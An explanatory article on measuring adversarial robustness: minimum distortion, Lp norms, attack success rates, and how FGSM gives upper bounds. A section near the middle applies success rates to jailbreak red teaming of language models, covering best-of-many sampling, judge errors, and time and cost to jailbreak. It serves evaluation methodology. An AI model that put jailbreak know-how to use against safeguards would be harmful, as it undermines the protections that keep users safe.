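# Estimating the adversarial robustness of neural networks: success rates, attack-based upper bounds and the CLEVER score

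## The smallest change to an input that alters the prediction

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "whale" or "turtle". Most classifiers in use are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose numerical settings (the weights) come from training on labelled images. A trained network can label most new photographs correctly and still mislabel one of them after a change too small to see. Its adversarial robustness is its resistance to such changes. One measure of this resistance, for a given image, is the size of the smallest change that alters the label.

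Researchers usually can't compute the size of the smallest change exactly for a large network, so they estimate it. They get estimates from above by running attacks, which search for a change that alters the prediction, and estimates from below by bounding how fast the network's output can change. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used both kinds of estimate on 18 classifiers built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ran four attacks (FGSM, BIM, CW and EAD) and computed an attack-free score called CLEVER.

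### Logits, margins and adversarial examples

An image enters the network as a list of numbers $x$, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 numbers. The network maps $x$ to one raw score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, called the logits. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. It preserves their order, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

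The margin of the predicted class $c$ over another class $j$ is the difference of their logits, $g(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$. The prediction changes when the margin over some other class falls below zero. The gradient of $g$ gives, for each input number, the rate at which the margin rises as that number rises and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also computes this one efficiently.

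"Margin" has two meanings in the literature. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the margin in output space from the margin in input space. The output-space margin is the difference between logits, which is easy to compute for any network. The input-space margin is the distance from the image to the nearest point where two classes tie, which is intractable to compute for deep networks. Here "margin" always means the output-space margin. It is a poor stand-in for the input-space margin, because multiplying every logit by ten makes every output-space margin ten times larger without changing the label the network gives any image.

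In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave the name "adversarial examples" to slightly altered images that a network misclassifies. They altered photographs so that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, labelled them all "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on 64 images. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, they designed changes with an average root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel that reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.3 made the same network misclassify only 4.3% of images.

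An untargeted attack succeeds when the altered image gets any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder. The attacks that Su and colleagues ran on each network are white-box, meaning the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients.

### Measuring the size of a change

Write the change as $\delta$, so that the altered image is $x + \delta$. An Lp norm, written $\|\delta\|_p$, condenses the whole list of pixel changes into a single size:

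- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, however many others change as well.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports distances for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so changing one grey pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1.0, not 255, in both L2 and L-infinity. Distances from different papers can be compared only after checking which scale each paper uses.

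Each norm has a dual norm, which measures gradients when the original norm measures changes. The dual norm of the margin's gradient $w$ is the fastest rate at which the margin can change with Lp distance, or formally the maximum of $w \cdot v$ over all $v$ with $\|v\|_p \le 1$. The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other.

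### The minimum distortion and its bounds

The minimum distortion of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction:

$$\Delta_p(x) = \min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ is a valid image with a label other than } c.$$

For a targeted attack, the network must classify $x+\delta$ as the target label $t$. The untargeted minimum is the smallest of the targeted minima across all labels other than the original, because any changed prediction must be one of those labels.

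Definitions differ slightly on what counts as a changed prediction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CLEVER, compares the new label with the network's original prediction. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the true label, so an image the network already misclassifies has a minimum distortion of zero. Su and colleagues exclude misclassified images, so the two definitions agree on the rest.

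An upper bound on the minimum distortion is the size of any change that succeeds. If one change of L2 size 0.8 flips the label, the smallest such change cannot be larger than 0.8. A lower bound is a radius within which no change succeeds. (The definition of an upper bound that Weng and colleagues print asks for an adversarial example at a distance of "at least" the bound. It should read "at most".)

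Anyone can check an upper bound by running the network once on the altered image, reading off the label and measuring the change. It doesn't matter how the attacker found the image or how good the attack was. A lower bound, by contrast, is a claim about every point within a given distance of the original image. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image may change by at most one step on the usual 256-step pixel scale. Each number can then go down, stay the same or go up, so the number of possible images has more than 71,000 digits. Even millions of failed attacks leave almost all of these images untested.

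Random trials are especially weak evidence of robustness. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, found that image networks tolerate random noise larger than the worst-case change by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. For 150,528 inputs that factor is about 388, so an image could survive every random trial at a given radius and still have an adversarial example hundreds of times closer. A gradient-based attack is a much better search, but its failure is also inconclusive, because it may have missed an adversarial example within the radius searched.

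Exact answers can be computed for small networks. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for verifying properties of such networks and proved that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proved that the hard cases do not depend on rare alignments of weights that a little noise would destroy. Under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network, even after independent random noise is added to all the weights, and even with a single hidden layer. The theorem concerns the worst starting network and does not establish how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

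So in most cases one has an interval, from a proved or estimated lower bound to an upper bound given by an attack, and it can be wide. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports upper bounds from an attack that are 1.5 to 5 times the proved lower bounds, on ten images. The true value could lie anywhere in between. Carlini and Wagner also point out that the upper bound from a poor attack may be correct but useless.

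### A linear example with two inputs

One case allows an exact answer by hand. Take a classifier with two inputs and two classes whose margin is linear, with a value of 1 at the starting point and a gradient of (3, 4) everywhere. A change $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ moves the margin to $1 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$. The prediction reaches a tie when $3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2 = -1$, and any slightly larger step in the same direction flips it. The minimum distortion is the size of the smallest change that reaches the tie:

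| Size of change measured in | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Minimum distortion | Change that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | L2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 1/5 | (−0.12, −0.16) |
| L-infinity | L1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 1/7 | (−1/7, −1/7) |
| L1 | L-infinity: max(3, 4) = 4 | 1/4 | (0, −1/4) |

In L2, the best change points directly opposite the gradient. In L-infinity, only the largest single change counts, so both inputs should change by the full amount. In L1, every unit of change counts equally, whichever input it is applied to, so the whole change should go to the input with the steepest slope. The three distances measure size differently, so it makes no sense to call the classifier "more robust" in L1 than in L2.

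In each row the answer is the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient:

$$\Delta_p = \frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_q}.$$

Franceschi and colleagues prove this for every $p$ from 1 to infinity, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits the general result to Melachrinoudis (1997). By the definition of the dual norm, a change of size $\|\delta\|_p$ can lower the margin by at most $\|w\|_q \|\delta\|_p$. In L2, every change shorter than 1/5 therefore leaves the margin above zero, which gives a lower bound of 1/5 on the minimum distortion. The change (−0.12, −0.16) has length 1/5 and brings the margin to zero, so the upper bound is also 1/5 and the minimum distortion is exactly 1/5.

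With more than two classes, we compute the ratio for each rival class and take the smallest, as *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) does for linear classifiers. The nearest rival may not be the class with the second-highest logit. If the example had a third class with a margin of 2 and a gradient of (12, 16), whose L2 norm is 20, that class would be only 2/20 = 0.1 away, even though its logit is further behind. The formula ignores the limits on pixel values. If the second input started at 0.1, lowering it by 1/4 would take it outside the allowed range, so the true L1 minimum would be larger than the formula gives.

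The same formula explains why imperceptible changes can be enough. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed that for a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ can shift the output by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, while the L-infinity size of the change stays at $\epsilon$. Suppose the margin is 10 and the average weight magnitude is 0.01. With 150,528 inputs, the L-infinity minimum distortion is 10/1,505, or about 0.0066, which is less than two steps of the 256-step pixel scale. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a trained linear model, a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Changing every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error to 99%.

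### When the gradient varies

A deep network's gradient changes from point to point, so the slope at the starting image does not determine where the margin reaches zero. For example, take a single input $t$ and let the margin at $t = 0$ be 1 with slope −5, so the formula gives 1/5 = 0.2. If the margin is $1 - 5t - 20t^2$, the slope steepens and the margin reaches zero at about 0.13. If it is $1 - 5t + 5t^2$, the slope flattens and the margin reaches zero at about 0.28. If it is $1 - 5t + 7t^2$, the margin never reaches zero. All three curves have the same value and slope at $t = 0$ as the straight line $1 - 5t$. The ratio can therefore be too large or too small, so for a nonlinear network it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

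Elsayed and colleagues use the ratio as an approximation inside a training objective. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply it repeatedly. They step to where the linear approximation predicts a tie, recompute the gradient there and step again until the label changes. Because the total change alters the label, it is an upper bound on the smallest change that does so, but they give no guarantee that it is the smallest. A lower bound requires replacing the slope at one point with the steepest slope anywhere in a region around the image (the local Lipschitz constant), which CLEVER estimates by sampling.

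### What pixel distance leaves out

Even an exact minimum distortion would cover only changes that are small in the chosen norm. Brightening every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image by 0.05 gives an L2 change of 11.2, though a viewer might barely notice. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a change of only 1. Slightly rotating or shifting a photograph can alter the pixel values along every edge without changing its content, and Szegedy and colleagues note that views of one object from different angles are relatively far apart in pixel space. A large minimum distortion is therefore weak evidence of robustness to rotation or lighting. The definition also counts any change of label, including one that is correct because the altered image now shows something else. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric perfectly matches human judgements of similarity, and they use Lp norms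 largely because earlier work did.

Minimum distortion is defined for a single image, so measuring a whole classifier requires combining the values for many images, and the method used affects how classifiers compare. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each distance by the L2 norm of its image and average the results. Scionis and colleagues instead plot, for each budget $\epsilon$ (the largest change allowed), the share of images whose minimum distortion exceeds it. Suppose one classifier has minimum distortions of 0.20 and 0.20 on two images, and another has 0.01 and 0.39. Their averages are equal, but at a budget of 0.1 an ideal attack fools only the second classifier, on one of the two images.

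## Success rate and attack success rate

Nobody can run an ideal attack on a large network, so researchers run a real one and measure its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted images on which it succeeds. Su and colleagues use "success rate" and "attack success rate" interchangeably. Papers differ in which images count as attempts and what counts as a success, and those choices can change the ASR a lot.

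### Which images count

Let $F(x)$ be the label the network gives to image $x$, and let $y_i$ be the true label of test image $x_i$. Let $S$ be the set of test images that the network labels correctly before any attack. For each image in $S$, the attack returns an altered image $x_i'$ whose distance from $x_i$ is at most the budget $\epsilon$. The untargeted and targeted rates are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{untargeted}}(\epsilon) = \frac{|\{i \in S : F(x_i') \neq y_i\}|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{targeted}}(\epsilon) = \frac{|\{i \in S : F(x_i') = t_i\}|}{|S|},$$

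where $t_i$ is the wrong label chosen in advance for image $i$. A targeted attack that produces some other wrong label has failed by this rule, so a low targeted rate doesn't mean that the images kept their correct labels. FGSM, the simplest attack that Su and colleagues ran, reached a randomly chosen target on fewer than 3% of images at every setting, and its untargeted rate was much higher.

Su and colleagues attack only correctly classified images, as in these formulas. An image that the network already misclassifies needs no attack, and counting it as a success would attribute the network's own error to the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), which describes a software library for attacks and defences, instead counts an attack as successful whenever the prediction changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Under that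 rule, an attack that moves a misclassified image to its correct label counts as a success.

Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack flips 600 of those 800. One experiment then yields four different percentages:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ASR over correctly classified images | 600 / 800 | 75% |
| ASR over all images | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
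| Error rate under attack | (200 + 600) / 1,000 | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The 200 images it got wrong at the start count against it, since an attacker can simply leave them alone. If $A$ is the ordinary accuracy and the ASR is the untargeted rate over correctly classified images, then

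$$\text{robust accuracy} = A \times (1 - \text{ASR}),$$

which here is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. A paper that reports both accuracy and ASR, and states the denominator, lets a reader work out the rest.

The denominator can decide which of two networks looks better. Suppose a second network classifies only 400 of the 1,000 images correctly, and the attack succeeds on 240 of those. Its ASR over correctly classified images is 60%, against 75% for the first network, so it seems more robust, but its robust accuracy is only 16%, against 20%. Dividing by all 1,000 images makes the second network look even better, at 24% against 60%, because the images it misclassifies without an attack are in the denominator but can't count as successes. By that measure, a network that misclassified every image would have a perfect score of zero.

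This matters for the 18 ImageNet networks, whose accuracies run from 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet to 82.7% for NASNet. Each network also has its own set of correctly classified images, so two rates can differ because the images differ. Su and colleagues checked for this by repeating their main comparison of attack distances on the 327 images that all 18 networks classify correctly, and the trends held. (Those images are probably easier than average, so the check doesn't cover the hard ones.)

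### Success at a given budget

An ASR without a budget means little, since an attacker allowed to replace the whole image can always succeed. Let $d_i$ be the attack distance for image $i$, the size of the smallest successful change the attack found, and set it to infinity if the attack found none. The untargeted rate at a budget $\epsilon$ is then the share of images whose attack distance fits inside it:

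$$\text{ASR}(\epsilon) = \frac{|\{i \in S : d_i \le \epsilon\}|}{|S|}.$$

An attack distance is an upper bound on the minimum distortion, so the measured ASR is at most the true share of vulnerable images, and the measured robust accuracy is at least the true robust accuracy. In the example with 1,000 images, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. The ASR counts an attack as failed both when there was no adversarial example to find and when the attack missed one, for instance because gradient masking left it without useful gradients.

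Suppose an attack searches up to a distance of 3.0 from each of five correctly classified images. It succeeds on four of them, at distances 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and fails on the fifth.

| Budget | Images fooled | ASR | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 40% |
| 2.0 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
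| 3.0 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 20% |

The ASR is a step function of the budget, rising at each attack distance. It can't fall as the budget grows, as long as the attacker keeps the smallest successful change found so far, because a change that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one. The curve for such an attacker is the one that matters for robustness. Some attacks instead use the whole budget every time, and they can succeed less often with a larger budget. For example, Su and colleagues found that FGSM's targeted success rate went down as $\epsilon$ went up.

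A single budget gives one point on each classifier's curve, and the curves of two classifiers can cross. In the earlier example, the first classifier has minimum distortions of 0.20 and 0.20 on two images, and the second has 0.01 and 0.39. At a budget of 0.1, an ideal attack fools only the second classifier, on one image. At 0.3, it fools the first on both images and the second on one. Neither classifier is more robust at every budget, so ranking them at one budget requires a reason for choosing that budget.

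Success rates are also little help in telling which network is harder to fool once they all approach 100%. At ordinary settings, BIM and the CW attack succeed on nearly every image for almost all of the 18 networks. The attack distances still vary, and Su and colleagues base their main comparison on those. Making the attack harder until the rates spread out again can mislead, because when they required the attack to succeed by a fixed gap in logits, a network that was among the easiest to fool had a success rate near zero.

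### Averages that leave out the failures

When a paper reports distances, the simplest way to handle images on which the attack failed is to drop them. But this can make a network look more robust when the attack improves. In the five-image example, the mean over the four successes is 1.25. If a strictly better attack also succeeds on the fifth image, at a distance of 2.8, the mean rises to 1.56 even though the network has not changed.

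The mean over successes can also get worse when the network resists the attack on more images. If retraining makes the network resist the original attack entirely on the image at 2.0 and leaves the results for the other images unchanged, the mean drops from 1.25 to 1.0.

The median handles both cases if it covers all five images and ranks failures above every success. It is 1.5 at the start, with the better attack and after retraining. The median of the successes alone is 1.25, and dropping failures distorts it for the same reason it distorts the mean. The full median is also a valid upper bound on the median minimum distortion, because replacing each minimum distortion with something at least as large can't lower the median. The mean over successes is not a valid upper bound on the mean minimum distortion over all images. If the four attack distances were exact and the fifth image had a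 minimum distortion of 10, the true mean would be 3.0, while the mean over successes would be 1.25, even though each of the four distances is a correct upper bound for its own image.

When more than half the attacks fail, the median distance is only known to lie above the search limit. The median is also insensitive to a few images with very small distances, and those may be what a user cares about most. The curve shows both the share of failed attacks and these small distances.

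Nicolae and colleagues calculate "empirical robustness" by dividing the size of each change by the size of its image and averaging over only the successful changes. If an attack works on one image in a thousand, that one image determines its score. Su and colleagues also average over successful attacks, but BIM and the CW attack fail so rarely in their main comparison that leaving out the failures can't matter much there.

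### Sampling error

A success rate measured on a sample of images differs by chance from the rate over all the images the sample stands for. For $n$ independently drawn images and a measured rate $\hat p$, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

At a rate of 75%, this is 2.7 percentage points either way with 1,000 images and 8.5 points with 100. The $n$ in the formula is the number of attempted images, so if the network classified only 800 of the 1,000 images correctly, the interval is 3.0 points either way.

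The approximation breaks down when the rate is near 0 or 100%, as it is under strong attacks. If an attack succeeds on all 1,000 images, the formula gives an interval of zero width. An exact calculation gives a lower bound of 99.7%, which is the lowest true rate that would produce 1,000 straight successes at least 5% of the time.

The uncertainty in a comparison of two networks depends on whether they are tested on the same images. Suppose an attack succeeds on 75% of images for one network and 72% for another. With 1,000 separate images for each, the 95% interval on the 3-point difference is about 3.9 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. If both networks are tested on the same 1,000 images, only images with different outcomes contribute to the difference. Suppose the attack succeeds against only the first network on 40 images and against only the second on 10. The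 difference is still 3 points, but the interval shrinks to about 1.4 points either way, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The image-by-image results are therefore worth publishing along with the two percentages.

None of these intervals accounts for error from a weak attack. Testing a million images would nearly eliminate the sampling error, but the ASR would still understate the true vulnerability by as much as before.

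### The same term for language models

ASR has also become the usual summary of adversarial tests of language models, known as red teaming. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 report ASR. The attacks are mostly jailbreaks, which try to make a model comply with a harmful request that it should refuse. These attacks involve no pixel distance and usually no true label. A judge, which may be a person, a word-matching rule or another model, classifies each response as a successful or failed attack.

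Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two such rates can be compared. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the rate for a wider group of patients. Defining that probability requires stating what kind of response counts as a success, which population of harmful requests is being studied, what the attacker may know and do, and how the results of several attempts at one request combine into a single success or failure. They list six different quantities that papers have reported as ASR.

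### One try and the best of many

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. If each try has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$ this is 98%. The value 392 comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own jailbreak method and 0.31 for an established one, both against the same version of Llama 2, a model from Meta. For their own method they drew 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising for judging, while for the established method they drew one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one. The new method may well be better, but these two figures aren't evidence that it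 is.

They then reran part of the experiment with 49 responses per request in every setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 0.2 across most settings of the model's randomness, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the randomness increased. The two rates can diverge because the best-of-49 rate depends on how the chances of success are spread over requests. If one request in five always succeeds and the other four never do, both rates are 20%. If all five succeed 20% of the time, the single-try rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. In another test, they gave a small Llama 2 model harmful requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, and the judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model with a similar number of attempts. The judges weren't identical,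 so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they cast doubt on how much the methods' sophistication added.

Repeated attempts mean something different for image classifiers than for language models. An ordinary classifier gives the same label to the same image every time, so an image either has an adversarial example within the budget or doesn't. Running an attack ten times from different starting points, or running ten attacks and keeping the best result, brings the ASR closer to the true share of vulnerable images and can't overshoot it. For a language model, the success rates for one try and for the best of 392 are different quantities, not better and worse estimates of the same one. Which rate to use depends on the attacker. Someone who can try all day will succeed at something like the best-of-many rate. In the US AI Safety Institute's tests of AI agents, repeating the attacks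 raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

Reported attack success rates can also hide differences in conversation length. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) measured both single-message and multi-message attacks. Depending on the model, the multi-message rate ranged from 35 percentage points lower to 55 points higher than the single-message rate, so one cannot be substituted for the other.

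### Errors by the judge

For an image classifier, checking success means comparing two labels. A judge of language-model responses makes mistakes, and these bias the ASR however many responses it reads. Let $\alpha$ be the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of real failures that it accepts by mistake. For one try per request, the average measured rate is

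$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems, each with $\alpha = 0.5$. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from either system, but the first scores 0.46 on average and the second 0.60. The scores differ because the judge's errors lower the first system's score and raise the second's. For the first system, the judge counts 76% of real successes and 16% of real failures as successes, which gives 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. For the second, it counts 90% and 30%, which gives 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. Even a reader who knew the judge's overall accuracy would conclude from these scores that the second system was less safe.

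If the error rates are known for each system, solving the equation for $\alpha$ removes the bias:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

For both systems, this ratio is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. In practice, learning the rates requires labeling a sample of responses from each system by hand, which few studies do.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were actually refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates a TPR of about 0.9 and an FPR of about 0.3 for simple pattern-matching judges. If 5% of attacks really succeed, such a judge reports a success rate of 33%, and only about one in seven reported successes is real.

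Wan and colleagues have since tested the problem on real outputs. They applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, all produced with one attack method. Their own hand labels put the success rate at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference easily explained by chance. One automated judge gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, so the two rank the models' vulnerability in opposite orders. Only the second gap remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and much of it arose because the judge counted refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons as successes, and Llama 3 produced more of them. The hand labels came from a single person, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth. Even so, this comparison shows the unequal judge error that Chouldechova and colleagues warned of.

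In the same experiment, Wan and colleagues also tested a second attack method, and all eight judges scored it 58 to 91 points higher than the first. Even a poor judge can rank two attacks correctly when the gap is this large, but a ranking based on a gap of a few points can easily depend on the choice of judge.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison:

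- **Conceptual coherence.** The two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing for the claim at hand. One try against the best of 392 fails here, even with a perfect judge and unlimited data.
- **Measurement validity.** Each ASR must be a sound measurement of its own probability. Unequal judge error breaks this condition, and so does a set of test requests that doesn't represent the harm in question.

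They examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that complying would clearly break the rules for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. A high success rate on those ten is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Using the same prompts and judge for every model doesn't solve this, because the procedure can be wrong for all of them, and the size of the error can differ between models.

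They recommend that a study define what it measures, make sure the quantities it compares match, check that complying with each test request would be harmful, and report the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method. Their argument doesn't apply to red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour, because one genuine success proves that the behaviour is possible, whatever the success rate.

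Both conditions also apply to image classifiers. Comparing a targeted success rate with an untargeted one, or L2 attacks with L-infinity attacks, violates coherence. A weak attack violates validity when the goal is to measure the true share of vulnerable images, and the error differs between networks if the attack suits one better than another. The attack can only underestimate that share, because a confirmed label change within the perturbation budget is never a false positive.

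The main reply accepts the criticism but disputes how far it goes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that safety benchmarks are not close to worthless. If a test of 520 independent prompts finds no harmful response, the true rate for such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass only 0.5% of the time, so a pass is strong evidence against a rate that high. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass 59% of the time, so a pass is only weak evidence against harms that rare. These figures also assume that the prompts are close to independent. If the prompts come in families of ten similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in a family, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

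Kaur also explains why a high ASR alone does not show that a test is good. Suppose an attack procedure succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. If it fails on a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. If it instead succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds, its ASR on unsafe models is the same, but a failure is no evidence about whether the new model is unsafe. Interpreting a failed attack therefore also requires the success rate on models known to be safe, which is hard to get.

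### Reporting practice in 2026

This work has not produced an official standard for reporting attack success rates. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide for comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to set objectives, run automated benchmarks and report the results, and guidance on other kinds of evaluation will follow. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, excludes red-team testing from its scope. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), models the difficulty of individual test items to quantify uncertainty better than simple averages do.

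The most specific proposals come from outside government. In Kaur's template, testers report the exact number of successes and trials, what counts as one trial, how many responses they drew per prompt and how strongly the results are correlated. In nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Wan and colleagues ask researchers to state their criterion for harm, publish the judge's instructions and cutoff, and consider using more than one judge. The cutoff alone can change the ASR considerably. On one set of scores from 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

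MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, reports a "Resilience Gap", which is the share of acceptable responses to ordinary test prompts minus the share under attack, with the same judge for both. This separates the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary failures, much as Su and colleagues do by leaving out misclassified images. But attacks can produce odd responses that the judge misreads more often, so its error rates may differ with and without the attack. In a later account of its methods, MLCommons (2026) therefore recommends checking the judge separately for each family of attacks.

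Some testers now measure the time or money a jailbreak takes because success rates have reached their ceiling, which is also why Su and colleagues relied on distances. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every system it tested, and that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The research organisation FAR.AI ranks models by the estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost varies more than a hundredfold across four models, and that no universal jailbreak was found below about $14,000 for the two strongest. Like attack distances, these figures are one-sided. A jailbreak that took 7 hours shows that 7 hours is enough, but a more skilled attacker might need less, and a jailbreak cheaper than $14,000 might exist even though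 the search didn't find one.

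## How FGSM, BIM, CW and EAD give upper bounds

Su and colleagues ran four attacks, which search for adversarial examples in two ways. FGSM and BIM look for any change within a fixed budget $\epsilon$ that alters the label. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack and EAD have no fixed budget and try to find the smallest change that alters the label. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion, but the attacks differ a lot in how close that bound tends to be.

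### FGSM: a single step

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by treating the network as linear near the image. They start from the training loss $J(x, y)$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to label $y$. The loss rises as the network becomes less confident in $y$. If the loss were linear, the most damaging change of L-infinity size $\epsilon$ would move every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$, each in the direction that raises the loss:

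$$x' = \text{clip}\left[x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))\right].$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, and clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the target label $t$ and subtracts the step, which makes $t$ more likely. The only parameter is $\epsilon$, and the attack computes only one gradient.

In the linear example with two inputs, changing the inputs by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ makes the margin $1 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$. With two classes, the loss rises exactly when the margin falls, so FGSM lowers both inputs by $\epsilon$. The margin becomes $1 - 7\epsilon$ and reaches zero at $\epsilon = 1/7$, the exact L-infinity minimum distortion. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for any logistic regression, which is a linear classifier with two classes.

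The same change also gives looser upper bounds in the other norms. Its L2 norm is $\sqrt{2}/7 \approx 0.202$, while the minimum is 0.2, and its L1 norm is $2/7 \approx 0.286$, while the minimum is 0.25. The gaps can be much wider for images, because FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, including those that barely affect the margin.

With three or more classes, FGSM can miss the exact distance even on a linear classifier. The loss gradient is then a sum of gradients that each push towards one rival class, weighted by that class's probability. The step therefore depends on all the rival classes and may not be the shortest way to reach the nearest one.

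Curvature causes a more serious problem. Suppose the margin is

$$g = 1 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2 + 20\delta_1^2.$$

Its value and gradient at the starting point are the same as before, so FGSM still lowers both inputs equally. Along that line the margin is $1 - 7\epsilon + 20\epsilon^2$, which falls to about 0.39 at $\epsilon = 0.175$ and then rises again. FGSM therefore fails at every budget, even though lowering the first input by 0.075 and the second by slightly more than 0.222 makes the margin negative and so gives an adversarial example.

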